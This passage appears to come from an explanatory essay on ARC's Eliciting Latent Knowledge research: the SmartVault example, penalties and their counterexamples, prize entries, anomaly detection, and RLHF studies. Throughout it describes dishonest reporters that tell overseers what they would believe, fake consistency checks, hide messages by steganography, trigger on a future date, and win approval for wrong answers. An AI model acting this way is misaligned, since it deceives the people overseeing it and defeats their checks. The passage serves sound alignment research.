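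Together the grandmasters went from 13 of 52 correct to 24 of 51. Results improved on eight of the 13 concepts, stayed the same on three and got worse on two. But no comparison group studied random AlphaZero positions, so the grandmasters may just have learned to look for surprising moves, though Schut and colleagues thought players this experienced were less prone to that. They did make this comparison for the weaker version of AlphaZero, which learned much less from random positions than from the concept positions. The evidence that the concepts themselves can be taught is therefore stronger for the network than for people.

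One concept that a grandmaster seemed to learn involved moving a bishop to provoke a weakness in the opponent's pawns, which made a queen sacrifice possible several moves later. The grandmaster already knew the idea of provoking a weakness, but using it to prepare a sacrifice for long-term advantage was unusual.

A fuller version of the study, *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap* (Schut, Tomašev and colleagues, 2023), describes a concept that a grandmaster apparently failed to learn, which involved gaining space and accepting the loss of a pawn. Before the teaching, the grandmaster found AlphaZero's move in one such position but missed the finer points of the plan. Afterwards, in a new position, the grandmaster rejected AlphaZero's pawn advance because the opponent could try to keep the extra pawn. The researchers thought that people prioritize material and king safety more than AlphaZero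 does. The grandmaster understood space, material and king safety, so the difficulty seems to have been in weighing them, which is a milder mismatch than a missing concept.

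## Can training penalise the human simulator?

The direct translator and the human simulator still scored equally with better labels, so ARC looked for a difference in how the two reporters work. A training method can measure a reporter's parameters and calculations as well as its answers. The impossibility theorem of Friedl and colleagues doesn't rule out this approach.

Christiano and colleagues add a penalty, or regulariser, to the loss:

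total loss = loss on the training answers + λ × penalty

Training can add a penalty, weighted by λ, to the reporter's loss. If the labels contain no errors, training favours whichever reporter has the lower penalty, however small λ is. ARC tried five penalties and found a counterexample to each, though it was much less confident in some counterexamples than in others.

### Complexity

The human simulator has to contain a whole human model of the world, including how its concepts relate to one another, while the direct translator only has to specify where each concept appears in the predictor's model. The direct translator may therefore need less information, in which case a penalty on the reporter's complexity would favour it. A simple version of this penalty is the sum of the squares of the reporter's parameters.

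Developers could widen the gap by training a separate reporter for each kind of question. A translator that only reports where the diamonds are needs very few concepts. A simulator still needs the rest of the human model to work out where a viewer would think the diamonds are.

The counterexample to a complexity penalty is a very large predictor. The simulator's complexity depends only on the human model, but the translator's can grow with the predictor. Suppose the predictor reasons about physical fields and the reporter has to count the people in a room. To translate, the reporter must get from fields to atoms, then to molecules, solid objects and finally people. Each extra layer may lengthen the translation while the simulator stays the same. Once the translator is the more complex of the two, the penalty favours the simulator. ARC admitted that this example is unrealistic and that the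 physical world has only finite complexity, but it thought other mismatches could have the same effect.

In *Answering questions honestly given world-model mismatches*, a post from earlier in 2021, Christiano had also considered using AI helpers to make the simulator more complex, much as in his earlier labelling scheme. The helpers would gather evidence in ingenious ways, but he doubted that the advantage would keep growing. Even a very capable helper might only be able to build smaller and smaller cameras, and a simulator might skip the details by working out how a contest between hiders and searchers would end. He also found it strange to need new physical sensors to learn something the model already represented.

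### The Game of Life

ARC worked out one counterexample in much more detail, using John Conway's Game of Life, a grid of square cells that are each alive or dead. At every step, a live cell survives if two or three of its eight neighbours are alive, and a dead cell comes to life if exactly three are. All other cells are dead at the next step.

In ARC's version, people can't see the cells. They see only how many are alive in each block of 1,000 by 1,000, and they explain these counts with a short list of objects:

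| Object | Live cells | Behaviour | Origin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Active | Varies | Grows and shrinks randomly | Collisions between objects |
| Stable | Varies | Stays still | Active regions, on 10% of steps |
| A | 4 | Stays still | Active regions, on 5% of steps |
| D | 5 | Moves diagonally | Active regions, on 2% of steps |

The predictor tracks every cell. It starts with a probability for each possible history of the grid, discards the histories that would have produced counts different from those observed, and rescales the remaining probabilities so that they add up to 1.

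Suppose someone asks for the probability that there is a D at a certain place at step 95. The translator looks up the five-cell pattern that makes up a D, checks each remaining history for it, and adds up the probabilities of the histories that contain it. The simulator turns each history into counts and works out which objects a person would infer from them. It then averages the probabilities that the person would give to a D being there.

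The answers differ when the counts don't show what the cells are doing. *Answering Questions Honestly in the Game of Life*, an earlier write-up of a week's work with Christiano, gives the example of a thick wall of unchanging cells that protects a moving object. An adversary replaces part of the wall with churning cells that keep their total constant. People see the same counts as before, so the simulator answers that the wall is intact, while the translator answers that it isn't.

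To compare complexity, ARC assumes that the routines for reading counts and searching histories are short. What remains is the translator's list of cell patterns, which grows in proportion to the size of the objects, and the simulator's rules about objects, which grow more slowly. Suppose, purely for illustration, that a pattern of n cells takes n bits and the rules take 100√n bits:

| Cells in the object | Translator's pattern | Simulator's rules |
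|---|---|---|
| 100 | 100 bits | 1,000 bits |
| 10,000 | 10,000 bits | 10,000 bits |
| 1,000,000 | 1,000,000 bits | 100,000 bits |

The same is true of computation. The translator compares every cell with its stored pattern, so its work grows in proportion to the object's size. Under ARC's assumption that people see larger objects more coarsely, the simulator's work grows more slowly. The simulator can therefore be both simpler and faster than the translator when objects are large enough.

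Both comparisons depend on the translator having no shortcuts. A large object made of repeated parts might have a short description, and a translator might recognise it from a few telltale cells. ARC claimed only that training could favour the simulator in a world without such shortcuts, which is enough for a counterexample.

### Computation time

The simulator reasons through a human model to answer even a single question, whereas the translator can look up something that the predictor has already inferred. ARC therefore proposed next to penalise the time a reporter takes to answer.

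A very large predictor is a problem here too. If it has 10¹³ variables, an answer may depend on so many of them that even a little work on each adds up to a lot of computation. But the simulator also needs more computation for difficult scenes, because it has to reason as well as it can in the human model to match labels from well-informed people. The translator saves computation by reusing the predictor's reasoning, and this saving might keep growing as the predictor does.

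Training can still favour the simulator if the scenes are easy to reason about in human terms. Adding arbitrarily hard problems, such as encrypted messages, wouldn't necessarily help, because the predictor may be unable to solve them too. The useful scenes are those that the predictor has worked out but that would take far more work to reason about in human terms. Translating must also save that work more efficiently than any shortcut the simulator might have.

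Christiano and colleagues had no such dataset but couldn't rule one out. They said this counterexample left much more hope than the earlier ones. They would also have settled for a reporter that wasn't fully honest. They thought the hardest part of the problem was finding any task that required direct translation, and that they would overcome it if the best-scoring reporter used direct translation as one step among others.

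### Late variables

A translator doesn't need the predicted video, which the predictor works out last, so ARC was suspicious of reporters that depended on it.

One possible penalty counts all the computation behind a reporter's answer, including the predictor's. ARC implements it by giving the reporter only the first video, the actions, and the random numbers from which the predictor generates one course of events. The reporter recomputes anything else it needs, and the penalty is the time this takes. Variables that come late in the predictor's computation add more to the penalty because the reporter has to recompute everything that leads up to them.

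Suppose a thief takes the diamond behind a fake screen, and long afterwards the screen tears in view of the camera. When asked whether the diamond is still there, the translator can answer "no" as soon as the calculation reaches the theft. The simulator has to continue the calculation until it determines whether the camera will show a tear.

The penalty works against this simulator, but another dishonest reporter can get a smaller penalty than either the simulator or the translator. In ARC's counterexample, a competent robber first tampers with the camera so that it will always show the diamond, and will steal the diamond only if nobody can find out. Suppose the tampering happens at minute 10, the robber decides at minute 60, and the video ends at minute 100. An ordinary simulator computes all 100 minutes and the translator computes 60. The dishonest reporter stops as soon as it finds a good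 argument that either the diamond will be there or people will believe it is. It finds one at minute 10 and answers "yes".

This shortcut never gives a wrong answer on scenes where people's beliefs are right, so training rewards the time it saves. An even faster reporter would stop once it could show that people were very unlikely to become confident that the diamond was gone.

### Fitting many predictors

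A translator is specific to one predictor. It might detect a diamond by testing whether variables 38 and 187 are equal, a test that would be meaningless if another predictor used those variables for something else. The simulator needs only the videos, so it works with any predictor that represents them in the same way. ARC therefore proposed penalising a reporter by the logarithm of the number of predictors it works with. A reporter works with a predictor if its answers look plausible to a person, given what that predictor forecasts.

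Nobody can count the possible predictors, so the rule searches for the simplest one that works with the reporter. If C is the complexity of a model, then roughly

penalty = C(predictor) − C(simplest predictor that works with the reporter) + C(reporter)

The reasoning is similar to that behind Christiano's earlier scheme for offsetting the complexity of an honest model. If people's model of the world is already known, describing how the predictor's model relates to theirs also describes much of the predictor.

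For example, suppose the predictor takes 1,000,000 bits, the translator 10,000 and the simulator 1,000. Suppose also that any predictor that works with the translator needs at least 10,000 bits, to supply the structure the translator refers to, while almost any predictor works with the simulator, so the minimum there is roughly 0. The translator's penalty is 1,000,000 − 10,000 + 10,000 = 1,000,000, which is lower than the simulator's penalty of 1,000,000 − 0 + 1,000 = 1,001,000.

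The rule needs two safeguards. A very simple predictor that is certain nothing interesting will happen would look plausible alongside any reporter, and the translator would lose its 10,000-bit advantage. People therefore have to check conditional probabilities too, such as what the predictor expects if a theft does occur. A reporter might also learn to make the search miss the simplest predictor, which would make the penalty too low. ARC thought that guarding against this would take a detailed analysis of how much the reporter simplifies each step of training.

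In the counterexample, the reporter memorises what the predictor should look like and spot-checks it at random before each answer. If the predictor is the expected one, the reporter answers like a human simulator, and otherwise it answers nonsense. This reporter works with exactly one predictor and takes hardly any extra time.

Memorising the predictor takes as many bits as the predictor does, and the discount can't be larger than that. The outcome depends on how simple the predictor is:

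| Predictor | Translator's penalty | Penalty of the simulator with a spot check |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000,000 bits | 1,000,000 | 1,001,000 |
| 500 bits | 10,000 | 1,500 |

In the second row, the translator contains far more information than the predictor, so most of that information can't help describe the predictor. The Game of Life shows that such cases are possible, because its rules fit in a few lines while its grid can be enormous.

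A real predictor must also know the initial state of the world, including that it contains people, and that state is not simple. Christiano and colleagues didn't think this made the method work, because the simulator describes those people as fully as the translator does and in fewer bits. But they said the question wasn't completely settled.

### Inconsistency across inputs

People can also compare a reporter's answers on many inputs. If two scenes are almost identical but tampering is obvious in only one, people might notice that a human simulator gives different answers.

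The ordinary simulator treats each scene separately. If developers choose groups of scenes at random, a dishonest reporter must keep its answers consistent with those it would give about scenes it isn't currently processing, and the number of combinations is exponentially large. An honest reporter doesn't have to account for these combinations, so ARC hoped that honesty might then require the least computation.

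Christiano and colleagues compare this to a result about interactive proofs, in which a checker with little computing power questions a powerful but untrustworthy prover. A single prover can work out the most convincing reply using polynomial memory (memory that grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size), so the checker can't verify claims that take more memory than that to decide. If there are two provers who can't communicate, neither knows what the checker has asked the other, so they need one story that holds up under every possible pair of questions. In general they can't find such a story even in exponential time. Honesty is therefore the provers' best policy for a much broader class of problems.

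The comparison gives some hope that lying would be difficult for a reporter. But computer scientists design the questions in these proofs so that no strategy is likely to make a false claim pass, whereas ARC suspected that any checks people could apply to a reporter would allow some consistent false story.

### Strange correlations

ARC's main example is a correlation that a person might find suspicious. A robber will steal the diamond unless the SmartVault stops them. On some inputs, the vault has a 1% chance of stopping the robber and a 1% chance of tampering with the sensors so that nothing seems to have happened. The diamond then appears safe about 2% of the time.

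Now let X be a harmless-looking feature of the vault's actions, such as reading the same location in a computer's memory over and over. This can corrupt nearby memory, a first step towards corrupting the camera. The predictor represents this and gives tampering a 49% probability when X is present. People can notice X but don't see why it matters, so they still give tampering a 1% probability. When X is present, the predictor gives about a 50% probability that the diamond will look safe, while people give 2%.

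The simulator takes the predictor's videos, half of which show a safe diamond, and explains them as a person would. A person who sees a safe-looking diamond thinks tampering and a successful defence are equally likely, because each had a 1% chance beforehand. The simulator therefore reports tampering in about 50% × 50% = 25% of cases and a safe diamond in another 25%. It almost never reports both, since either alone would explain the video.

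| Reporter | Tampering | Diamond safe | Both | Both, if the two were independent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct translator | 49% | 1% | 0.5% | 0.5% |
| Human simulator | 25% | 25% | 0.5% | 6% |

These are ARC's figures, but 0.5% is the probability a person would give to both events happening after seeing a video that looks safe. Only half the videos look safe, so the simulator's overall probability should be about 0.25%, which makes the correlation slightly stranger.

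A human checker can spot this without understanding computer memory. The developers ask the reporter four yes-or-no questions about many inputs: whether X is present, whether there was tampering, whether the diamond is safe and whether it looks safe. From the frequencies of the 16 possible combinations of answers, the checker can see that people greatly underestimate how often the diamond will look safe when X is present. The checker can then infer that X helps with either tampering or defence, and can penalise the negative correlation that a simulator would produce. If people overestimated instead, the simulator would produce a positive correlation, and the checker would penalise that.

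Honest answers may be negatively correlated too, perhaps because the vault has the resources to do only one of the two. ARC argued that the simulator's correlation will always be more negative when people have underestimated. But a checker who doesn't know how correlated the honest answers are can't be sure how much correlation is too much.

### How a reporter could hide it

In *Answering questions honestly given world-model mismatches*, Christiano suggested that requiring certain events to be independent might rule out the human simulator. But the instrumental policy, BAD, would still score at least as well as any other reporter.

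In ARC's version, the dishonest reporter starts with the simulator's answers and looks for pairs of events that would seem suspiciously correlated. It then shifts its answers to offset the correlation without changing what they imply about the video. In the vault example, it could report a 29.3% chance of tampering, a 29.3% chance that the diamond is safe and an 8.6% chance of both. The two events are now independent, and the diamond still appears safe on the video half the time. But the predictor's probability that the diamond is really safe is only 1%.

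The check can't distinguish the honest answer from one that swaps the probabilities of tampering and a safe diamond. A reporter that gave 1% for tampering, 49% for a safe diamond and 0.5% for both would pass as easily as the translator, because a person who knows only that X helps with one or the other can't tell which. ARC noted that a cheating reporter might look more consistent than an honest one, since it can add whatever correlations the checker prefers, while honest answers will sometimes conflict with people's mistaken beliefs.

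Cheating also has to take little computation. Most of the computation involves only the human model, so it is negligible compared with running a huge predictor. Finding out which way people are wrong about X seems to require running the predictor several times, but the reporter could use a model of intermediate size instead. If the human model has N variables and the predictor has 10¹² × N, a model with 2N variables would probably be enough to find real errors in people's beliefs. If computation is proportional to size, running this model 1,000 times would take about one five-hundred-millionth of the computation needed to run the predictor once.

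ARC gave two general reasons to expect that cheating on consistency checks would succeed. First, people seem to need a preference for simple explanations to choose among consistent stories, which they wouldn't need if only the true story could pass the checks. Second, the computation needed to seem consistent to people depends mainly on the human model, so it needn't grow with the predictor. Christiano and colleagues called this argument "very far from watertight" and thought that some consistency check might well give the translator a large computational advantage. They didn't qualify the counterexample to the complexity penalty in this way.

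### Combining penalties with imitative generalisation

ARC at first thought the core difficulty was finding any loss that preferred the translator. After this work, several of its techniques seemed to deal with the simplest simulator, and it was no longer sure there was a fundamental obstacle. None of its three more ambitious ideas had a clear counterexample, but they were also less precise.

The first approach allows that the best-scoring reporter may still be dishonest. In the camera example, the dishonest reporter searches for an argument that the diamond is there or that people will think it is, so part of the reporter must represent what it means for the diamond to be there. If developers knew which other tricks the reporter used, they could train a translator to score well in combination with those tricks, then keep only the translator.

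The developers won't know the tricks in advance, so ARC proposed using imitative generalisation, which searches for information that would help people perform well. A person with AI assistance tries to get the best possible score under the penalties, and the search finds whatever information helps them. This might be a method for locating the diamond in the predictor and another for predicting what viewers will believe. The developers then ask the same person to use this information to answer truthfully.

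ARC thought it plausible, but less than 50% likely, that it could improve the penalties enough for a typical dishonest reporter to contain a translator. The method would also have to find the tricks as well as gradient descent does and present them in a form people can use, which might take more resources.

### Compressing the reporter

The penalty for fitting many predictors uses the reporter to shorten the predictor's description, so it works badly when the predictor is already simple. ARC's second idea was to shorten the reporter as well. Developers would specify only part of the reporter, and training would fill in the rest so that its answers were consistent with what people already know, as in ARC's example of finding diamonds among quarks.

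In the Game of Life, the translator might not have to store the pattern for a D. It could describe a D as a small group of cells that moves diagonally and emerges from active regions, and leave training to find the pattern. If this could shrink the 10,000-bit translator in the 500-bit world below 1,500 bits, the translator would beat the simulator with the spot check.

Consistency alone is too weak a condition to penalise the human simulator. *Answering Questions Honestly in the Game of Life* considers a rule that translating a state into human terms and then predicting ahead should give the same result as predicting ahead in the AI's terms and then translating. A translation that sends every state to an empty grid satisfies this rule perfectly. Requiring the right answers on training questions would exclude the empty grid, but it would leave the problem of excluding the human simulator,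 which ARC met in the quark example. ARC thought the main advantage of this approach was that a way to exclude the simulator could be learned from data during training.

### Reasons for consistency

ARC was probably most excited about asking why a reporter's answers are consistent. People expect a diamond that is in the room at minute 10 to still be there at minute 11. Suppose one unit in the predictor represents the diamond's presence at minute 10 and another represents it at minute 11, with a strong connection between them. That connection is a short explanation of why a translator's answers match people's expectation. A simulator's answers match it because the simulator searches for a story that people would find consistent, and the videos happen to support one.

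A "reason" here is a way of verifying that the answers are probably consistent without simply running the whole model on many inputs. Developers could train a reporter together with a reason for its consistency and penalise bad reasons. ARC considered three ways to judge them:

- Prefer short reasons, in the hope that the translator's consistency follows from simple local facts like the connection between the two units.
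- Prefer reasons that depend on the predictor over reasons that depend on the reporter, though ARC didn't know how to define this.
- Treat the reason as evidence for the hypothesis that the predictor and people are describing the same reality and that the reporter matches up the right parts.

For the last of these, developers would compare how likely they were to find such a reason if the hypothesis were true with how likely they were to find one for a random reporter. If the hypothesis had prior odds of one in 2¹⁰⁰⁰, the reason would have to be more than 2¹⁰⁰⁰ times as likely under the hypothesis as under a random reporter before the hypothesis became the better explanation. A simulator's consistency would be weak evidence that the match was right, because the simulator's search for consistent stories would explain it either way.

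Checking why a reporter's answers are consistent would make consistency harder to fake. If a reporter were consistent because it had learned to predict what its trainers expected, the check would reveal that. But ARC couldn't define exactly what counts as a reason, and its later research centred on that problem.

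## What did the prize contest and ARC's later research change?

ARC's own proposals were either broken or too vague to break, so it asked other people for theirs. In early 2022, ARC's *Prizes for ELK proposals* offered $5,000 to $50,000 for any training strategy that could handle every counterexample published by then. An entry could qualify even if it didn't work, as long as it forced the breaker to assume something new about the test case.

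ARC received 197 proposals and, according to its *ELK prize results*, awarded 32 prizes of $5,000 to $20,000 and 24 honourable mentions of $1,000, for a total of $274,000. ARC's *ELK First Round Contest Winners* names Sam Marks as the winner of the largest early prize, $20,000. ARC found several ideas new, but most entries explored approaches it had already considered. This suggests ARC had found the obvious approaches, though the entrants had all read the same report, which probably influenced their ideas.

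### Making the reporter useful to another AI

Some entrants proposed rewarding reporters whose answers vary more, because when two plans lead to identical footage but only one ends in a theft, the direct translator's answers differ while the human simulator's stay the same. The counterexample is a reporter that uses the predictor's internal state as a source of random numbers. If a viewer would think there was a 10% chance of tampering, this reporter answers "tampering" a tenth of the time, regardless of what happened.

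The largest group of prizewinners proposed training a second AI on the reporter's answers, perhaps to guess the predictor's internal state, and rewarding the reporter when the second AI did well. Honest answers would carry useful information in a simple form, while random answers would be hard to learn from.

This fails if the reporter hides messages in its answers (steganography). For example, it could write "the diamond is there" or "the diamond's there" to signal one bit, and ten such choices would give 1,024 possible messages. Entrants could block this by allowing only short, fixed answers and requiring them to be consistent. But a reporter might still encode information in its answers about facts that viewers can't check, including whether there was any tampering. ARC wasn't sure that a reporter could do this efficiently and counted it as a substantial new assumption, so these entries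 won prizes.

### Continuity

Marks's proposal, like an earlier attempt by Christiano, used the jump in the human simulator's answers. In the example, a thief puts a screen showing a picture of the diamond in front of the camera, taking 1 second on the first attempt and half as long on each later one. On the tenth attempt, the screen goes up in about 0.002 seconds, between two frames, so the video doesn't show it going up. The simulator reports nine thefts and then a safe diamond, while the translator reports ten thefts. Developers could therefore penalise a reporter whose answers change sharply when the predictor's internal state barely changes.

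In ARC's counterexample, the predictor describes the world in sentences. Inserting "not" changes the text very little but can change the scene completely, so an honest reporter's answers will change abruptly too. Developers could try to make the predictor use a smoother representation, but small changes in the world itself can also have abrupt effects. For example, a slight change in a ball's momentum can abruptly change where it is a few seconds later. ARC found no measure of continuity that reliably favoured the translator.

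### Training reporters in sequence

Several winners proposed starting with a simple predictor, for which honest translation might be easiest, and making it more complex in small steps. The reporter would be penalized only for how much it changes at each step. Suppose a translator for the final predictor takes 10,000 bits and a human simulator takes 1,000. If there are 200 steps and each adds 50 bits to the translator, staying honest always requires a smaller change than switching to the simulator, even though the finished translator is ten times longer than the simulator.

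This fails if the predictor develops a new prediction method. In the Game of Life, it might begin by tracking cells and later also track whole moving objects. The translator then needs a complete new set of rules, even if the new method only slightly influences the forecasts at first. If those rules take 3,000 bits, adding a simulator for the new method takes fewer. The result is a reporter that is honest about only some of the predictor's knowledge.

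ARC found counterexamples to the other main approaches too:

| Proposal | Counterexample |
|---|---|
| Let the reporter read only a few parts of the predictor's state | Sometimes fewer parts are enough to show what people will believe than what is true |
| Compress the predictor's state before the reporter sees it | The most compact summary may be a list of what a viewer would believe |
| Edit the state until one answer changes, then check whether the other answers still make sense | The reporter treats the edit as a coded message and describes what a person would expect in that situation |
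| Let the predictor pass work to an AI that reasons in human terms | The reporter invents a scene containing a computer that runs whatever calculation the predictor needs |
| Penalise reporters that developers can easily adapt to predict people | The reporter scrambles its own program so that nobody can adapt it |

These counterexamples mostly assume that human simulation is much simpler and faster than honest translation. Nobody tested them on a trained network, so they don't show how often the proposals would fail in practice. ARC also cautioned that failing to win a prize didn't reliably mean an idea lacked value.

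### From answers to explanations

In December 2021, Christiano and colleagues were optimistic about 2022 and hoped to end it either much closer to solving ELK or with a clear understanding of what made it difficult. By November 2022, ARC had moved almost entirely to the approach it had found most exciting, examining the reasons for consistency. ARC's *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK* described a way to use such reasons without training a reporter.

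The method starts with a regularity in the predictor's forecasts, which is that footage of the training scenes shows a diamond that looks the same from one moment to the next and from every camera. Developers look for an explanation of how the predictor's parameters produce this regularity. One predictor might use a rule that objects persist, while another might simulate light reflecting off a stable arrangement of atoms. When the predictor also forecasts footage of a diamond for a new plan, the method checks whether the same explanation applies.

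If a thief swaps the diamond for a fake between two frames, the picture stays the same because the thief copied the diamond's appearance, not because the atoms stayed where they were. The method would detect even an atom-by-atom replica. Normally the arrangement persists because small disturbances can't break it up, but here somebody designed a huge disturbance to leave no trace.

ARC didn't expect to prove why a large network behaves as it does, so it looked for a general theory of heuristic arguments. Such an argument gives a best estimate that further arguments can revise. The usual example is twin primes, which are pairs of primes that differ by 2. Near a large number n, about one number in ln n is prime. If whether n is prime were independent of whether n + 2 is prime, both would be prime about 1/(ln n)² of the time, and adding this up over all n suggests that there are infinitely many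 pairs. The two aren't quite independent, because if n is odd then so is n + 2. Correcting for this changes how common the pairs are expected to be but not the conclusion.

### Finding the unusual reason

An explanation of a real predictor may include many mechanisms, and nobody will know which ones involve tampering. ARC proposed choosing a small number ε that is larger than the total share of training scenes that the tampering mechanisms account for. Any set of mechanisms that accounts for at least 1 − ε of the training scenes might then be the complete set of good ones, so the method flags a new scene if at least one of these sets fails to explain it.

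In an invented example, four mechanisms make the diamond look safe:

| Mechanism | Share of training cases |
|---|---|
| Nobody tries to steal the diamond | 70% |
| A locked door stops the thief | 29.94% |
| A trapdoor stops the thief | 0.05% |
| The thief tampers with the camera | 0.01% |

If ε is 0.02%, a set can leave out tampering, because the others account for 99.99% of cases, but it can't leave out the trapdoor. The method, which doesn't use the names in the left-hand column, therefore flags a new scene with tampering and accepts one with the trapdoor. If ε is 0.1%, it flags both. If ε is 0.005%, it accepts both, so the owner loses the diamond.

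The developers also have to limit which sets they allow. If a set could include or exclude individual scenes instead of whole mechanisms, some set would always exclude the new scene, and the method would flag everything.

This avoids the hardest part of ontology identification, because nobody needs a map from the predictor's concepts to human ones. But the owner learns only whether the footage has its usual cause, not where the diamond is or who took it. She also needs training scenes that are almost free of tampering, including tampering that people can't detect.

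### When a good defence looks suspicious

If the training scenes include no attempted thefts, the method may flag a clever new defence by the SmartVault along with any tampering, because both make the diamond look safe for an unusual reason. This is a serious problem because the owner wanted a powerful AI to find defences nobody had thought of.

ARC suggested adding a second sensor, such as a pressure plate under the diamond. In the training scenes, the camera and the plate agree because both depend on the diamond being there. A new defence affects both sensors by keeping the diamond in place, but a thief who fakes both readings makes them agree whether or not the diamond is there.

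The revised test requires an explanation to account for each sensor reading in the new scene, but lets it leave the agreement between them unexplained where it can. With tampering, the explanation can include "the thief fakes the camera" and "the thief fakes the plate" but omit that one thief did both, so the test flags the scene. With a genuine defence, both readings depend on the diamond being safe. The explanation already includes the fact that a safe diamond makes the sensors agree, because it needed that fact to account for the training scenes, so the agreement is explained and the test passes the scene.

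This brings back part of ontology identification, because the method now has to locate the diamond as the common cause of two observations. Looking for a common cause is similar to the idea behind natural latents. ARC thought the test was plausible for simple kinds of explanation, but mostly set it aside until ARC had a better definition of an explanation.

### Estimating rare failures

ARC had another use for explanations. A model might behave well in every test and cause a disaster only in circumstances that the tests didn't include. *Low probability estimation* (Hilton, 2025) gives the example of a deceptive model that behaves normally until it detects that the year is 2032. Adversarial training requires finding an input that causes the bad behaviour and training the model on it. *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (Wu and Hilton, 2025) instead proposes estimating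 how likely such inputs are, which doesn't require finding one.

ARC's *Competing with sampling* (2025) illustrates how an explanation could help. Suppose a detector classifies an output as catastrophic only if three conditions all hold, and the explanation shows that they are independent. If each has a probability of one in a million, the probability of a catastrophe is

10⁻⁶ × 10⁻⁶ × 10⁻⁶ = 10⁻¹⁸.

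Random testing would need about 10¹⁸ samples to find this out. Estimating the three conditions separately takes about three million.

The detector raises the original problem again, since a model smarter than the detector could fool it. ARC acknowledged this but mostly left it out of its work on sampling.

### Matolcsi's objections

David Matolcsi worked at ARC from October 2023 to January 2025 and left sceptical. ARC recommended his series of posts to readers interested in objections to its plans. In the first post, *Obstacles in ARC's agenda* (Matolcsi, 2025), he wrote that ARC usually estimated its chance of success at 10–20% and that his own estimate was much lower.

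He worried most about empirical regularities. A language model follows "Barack" with "Obama" because its training text did, and nothing inside the model explains it further. But if developers can accept facts like this without explanation, they might also accept "the model behaves well when asked to", which could hide deception. He didn't see how ARC would decide which regularities need an explanation.

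Asking for deeper explanations has its own drawback. Suppose a model knows that apples fall and that the Moon orbits the Earth, but doesn't connect the two. A search for the best explanation might use up its resources rediscovering gravity, which the model never knew, before it found any deception.

Some explanations also depend on goals. People expect a shop to have food because the staff are competent and their job is to stock the shelves. Likewise, they can expect the SmartVault's cameras to show a diamond because a competent AI has that goal, but this explanation holds whether the AI guards the diamond or fakes the footage.

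Matolcsi had similar doubts about anomaly detection. If a thief and the vault fought over the diamond with tiny robots that had never appeared in training, he found it hard to believe that the method would accept an honest defence and still flag tampering. A deceptive AI that had always done whatever would gain it power might also go undetected, because its good behaviour in training and its later attack would have the same explanation.

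One person replied to Matolcsi that gradient descent learns which facts to memorise and which to derive without anyone specifying this, so a good loss for explanations might do the same. Matolcsi answered that gradient descent succeeds at this because it prefers simplicity, which doesn't rule out deceptive models. The explanation also has to reveal deception even when doing so doesn't improve the model's forecasts. ARC had a similar difficulty with reporters. An ARC researcher who also replied eventually agreed that no realistic application could avoid empirical regularities.

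In 2026, a researcher who had returned to ARC, evidently Christiano, gave a bolder answer. ARC now aimed to explain everything in a purely computational system. For example, its method should be able to calculate how much losing a queen lowers a chess program's chance of winning, without playing the games. Only facts about outside data would remain unexplained, and the method would favor simple ones. It could therefore start from "Obama follows Barack", but not from "this model always behaves well", which is about as complicated as the model itself.

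This gives a clearer distinction than ARC had in 2025, but it requires explaining far more. The researcher acknowledged that separating facts about data from facts about computation would still take substantial work.

### Where the work stands

In 2025, ARC gave itself a concrete test called the matching sampling principle. Suppose someone estimates a network's average output by running it on k random inputs. The expected squared error is the variance of the outputs divided by k. ARC conjectures that, given a suitable explanation of the network's structure, a method that reasons from that structure can do at least as well in about the same time. The explanation may be as long as the network and just as incomprehensible to people.

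Such a method can't assume that untested inputs resemble tested ones. In ARC's example, a network takes n-bit inputs, and the structure analyzed so far suggests an average output of 0. If the method checks 100 inputs and the output is 1 every time, it should estimate the average at only 100/2ⁿ, whereas random sampling would estimate it at 1. The method can reach 1 only by finding an explanation for why the outputs are all 1.

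By November 2025, ARC believed it had a method that matched sampling for networks with random weights, and it had made partial progress on two-layer networks in which only the second layer was trained. In 2026 it launched a public contest, the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge, to improve its algorithms for random networks. These results are easier to check than a thought experiment about a vault, but random networks haven't learned anything, so they have no latent knowledge to elicit.

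ARC plans to record a trained network's structure as training adds it. This responds to a difficulty that also appeared in the contest, where a reporter could scramble its own program. Most cryptographers think a program can be scrambled so thoroughly that nobody can learn more from its code than from its outputs. Recording the structure during training might remove the need to unscramble the network afterwards. In an overview ARC published in 2026, a researcher admitted that the organisation doesn't fully understand a single non-trivial example of turning such structure into better estimates.

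The same overview lists mechanistic anomaly detection as optional and mostly on hold. Its author wrote that nobody had turned the idea into a well-defined mathematical conjecture. He didn't think anyone at ARC could spell out how it would work, although many of his colleagues remained optimistic.

ARC therefore only partly achieved the weaker alternative it had hoped to reach in 2022. By that November, it understood more clearly that its favoured approach lacked a definition of an explanation and a way to find one. It had no solution to ELK, and still had none in 2026.

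Christiano, who had left ARC in 2024, returned as executive director in August 2026. He gave ARC about a 10% chance of achieving its most ambitious goals before AI made its researchers' work obsolete. He thought it very likely that every computational phenomenon has a good explanation, but saw a less than 50% chance that finding the explanation is roughly as easy as finding the phenomenon. He also thought that if ARC was going to fail, there was a good chance it would find out within 6 to 12 months.

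His plan is to explain purely computational behaviour first, then behaviour that depends on real-world data, and finally facts that nobody can observe directly. For the last stage, he wants to define the diamond's presence as whatever causes the regularities that people observe. He said his account of why this should work was far from complete.

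## Do today's models report what they know or what people would say?

ARC's work was mostly theoretical, but other researchers have looked for latent knowledge in trained language models. A language model predicts text. It reads text in small pieces called tokens, and each of its layers produces a long list of numbers, called activations, for every token. A reporter can be a probe, which is a simple formula applied to the activations. It can also be a second model that takes the activations as input, or the first model's own answers to questions.

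### What a telling experiment needs

Overall accuracy is weak evidence of which reporter training has produced. Suppose people would answer 900 of 1,000 test questions correctly, and the model knows the answers to those 900 and to 50 more. A human simulator scores 90% and a direct translator 95%. A few flaws in the translator could hide that gap. The difference is larger on the 100 questions that people get wrong, where the simulator scores zero and the translator 50%.

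An informative experiment therefore needs questions that its labellers would get wrong. The researchers must learn the true answers another way, perhaps from a record of who wrote a text or by planting the fact in the model. They also need evidence that the model has the answer, since a translator can't report an answer the model doesn't have. The reporter must not train on true labels for such questions, because the SmartVault's owner won't have any. It also shouldn't be able to work out the answer from the text or its own memory, or a correct answer won't show that it got it from the model.

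### Training on approval

In 2024, Jiaxin Wen and colleagues studied reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which adjusts a model to produce answers that people rate highly. Their evaluators had a few minutes to judge answers to reading questions or short programs, while the researchers used answer keys and program tests to determine which answers were right. RLHF made the models better at convincing people but no better at the tasks. The rate at which evaluators approved wrong answers rose by 24.1% on the reading questions and 18.3% on the programs.

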